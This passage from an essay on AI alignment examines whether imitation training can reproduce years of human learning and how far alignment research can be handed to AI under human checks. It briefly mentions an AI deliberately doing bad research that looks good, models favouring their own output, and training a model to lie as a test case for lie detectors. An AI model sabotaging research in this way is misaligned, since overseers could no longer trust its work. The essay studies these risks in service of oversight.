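All of these plans assume that the imitated person can learn as she thinks. In March 2026 Steven Byrnes argued that imitation training cannot produce a system that does this for long. He meant the kind of learning that turns a 15-year-old into a world expert over twenty years. More room for notes would not be enough for this, because she comes to understand things in ways she could not before.

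Byrnes's argument starts with a program that learns to play the video game Breakout. The program begins with random moves and improves over a million rounds by adjusting its own internal numbers. Throughout this process, developers train a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict each move. They then freeze the transformer's internal numbers and let it play. Byrnes accepts that it could copy the kinds of play in its training data. But he predicts that it would not discover better strategies over the next ten million moves, as the original program would. To do that, it would have to reproduce millions of changes to another network's numbers while its own stayed the same.

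Byrnes agrees that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could imitate years of human learning, since it could find and run the original learning program. A transformer searches a much narrower range of possibilities. He expects a language model to be good at imitating someone as they are today, or after a month on an introduction to a new branch of mathematics, but he doesn't expect it to imitate the years in which that person builds a new field.

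He illustrates this with a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Developers remove every trace of the subject from a language model's training text. They then give the trained model several linear algebra textbooks to read and ask it hard questions that the books do not answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. Each sentence in a textbook connects ideas that make no sense to a beginner, such as "eigenvector" and "determinant". A human student's brain changes over weeks or months of study, so a sentence that was nonsense in the first week is clear by the tenth. The model instead processes the whole textbook from scratch for each word it writes.

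One reader replied that the model could write notes for itself. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred, and nothing can flow back to an earlier layer. But each word the model writes is fed back in at the first layer, so a long chain of notes allows many more steps of reasoning. The model might learn to write explanations that its own early layers could quickly absorb. Its notes would then hold a new idea much as a trained network's weights do.

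Byrnes answered that notes are just more textbook material, so if no textbook can explain eigenvectors to this model in one pass through its layers, notes can't either. He added that a student who could send her finished notes back to her earlier self would save little work, because the earlier self would still have to learn to understand them. The reader agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning but thought that more training could improve them. A single word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry only about 17 bits at most. Many words together can carry a lot, but neither side could say how much a future model might learn from them.

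Researchers have claimed to train networks that learn how to learn by watching other programs improve. Byrnes is not convinced. He compares the results to watching a friend take an hour to beat the final opponent in a game, then beating it yourself in five minutes. You have learned that opponent's weak point without learning how to find weak points. A better test would end the record of the teacher's play before the teacher had mastered the game, then check whether the student went on to overtake the teacher. One reader who offered a counterexample conceded that its main graph did not show this. Another had trained a small network on a simple gambling task with 50 steps and found that it kept learning up to step 100, which is at least the right kind of evidence.

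Other readers suggested letting the network's weights change as it works. Byrnes expects somebody to find a good way to do this eventually, but points out that the improvement would then come from the new learning method, not from imitation. This matters for safety because the argument for trusting a copy of Ada is that it does what she would do. If the copy spends the equivalent of a century changing itself by some other rule, there is no record of Ada to check whether it is still changing as she would.

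### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their impressive results, had not come up with useful new concepts. Results since then have been much more impressive. In July 2026 an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. In November, on the third day of a run, an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026).

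These results show that systems built on language models can do more than repeat what people already know. They don't test Byrnes's main prediction, because the models had learned linear algebra and most of the rest of mathematics in training. The models could combine ideas already in their weights, which he always expected them to do well. Nobody has trained a strong model without linear algebra to see what happens. But the results make the limit he predicts less important in practice. If existing ideas are enough to settle problems that experts couldn't settle for decades, they may be enough for a good deal of alignment research too.

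They are weaker evidence about imitation. Developers reward such models for correct answers as well as training them to predict text, so their success doesn't show that a copy of a mathematician would have found the same proofs. People can also check each result without trusting the system that found it. Anyone with a computer can verify the Jacobian counterexample, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has certified the quantum one.

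### Handing alignment research to AI

Current plans to automate alignment research resemble the older proposals in that developers who do not know how to align a very capable system hope an AI will work it out. But under the current plans, people can give an AI one piece of research at a time, look at the result and decide what to do next, without needing an exact copy of a researcher or a million rounds of reflection.

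In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith considers two main ways these plans could fail, apart from a lack of time. People may be unable to tell good research from bad, or the AI may deliberately do bad research that looks good. He thinks the danger of misjudging the work is smaller for experiments than for conceptual research, such as arguments about the behaviour of much more capable systems. He therefore suggests automating experiments first and using them to improve evaluation of the rest. People can judge the research itself or examine the process that produced it, for example by studying the AI's internal workings.

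Two reports from late 2026 fit this division. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between early 2024 and late 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI help with the research. The research group Epoch AI examined less well-specified work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any of them. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system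 that might have to judge research.

### Work that others can check

Suppose one team trains a model to lie about a particular subject and asks an AI researcher for a way to detect the lie. The team knows what it planted, so it can tell whether the method works, even if the AI researcher is careless or dishonest. It can repeat the test with a hundred different lies. Each failure would reveal a weakness in the method, though passing would not prove that the method catches lies that arise naturally.

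Suppose the team asks the AI researcher what should count as a lie, including whether it is a lie to let a patient keep a comforting false belief. The team can check that the answer is consistent and fits obvious cases. For difficult cases, it can compare the answer only with its own opinion, which it was hoping to improve on. If the AI then uses its own definition to grade the detection methods, a mistake in the definition will make bad methods look good.

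Much alignment research lies between these two. Whether a training method will remain safe for a much more capable system is a factual question, but testing it directly would require building the system, and by then it may be too late to learn from the result. Lean could check a proof of safety, but somebody would still have to decide whether the formal statement captured what they meant by "safe".

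The water company can make the same separation. It can let an AI design the pump schedule, because engineers can check the schedule in a simulator and then against meter readings. It can also let the AI describe how a new reservoir would affect bills and the village. But if the company asks a model of Ada how many homes a lower bill is worth, it can't check the answer by measuring anything.

Christiano later described an approach that relies less on the imagined person. The AI should keep people safe, let them deliberate however they like and preserve their options, and then do what they decide. Living people might still reflect badly, and his first attempt to define this goal exactly again relied on imagined humans who score the AI after a very long time. But in the informal version, the villagers can help decide what happens to their village, and everyone can change their mind as long as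 the village hasn't been flooded.
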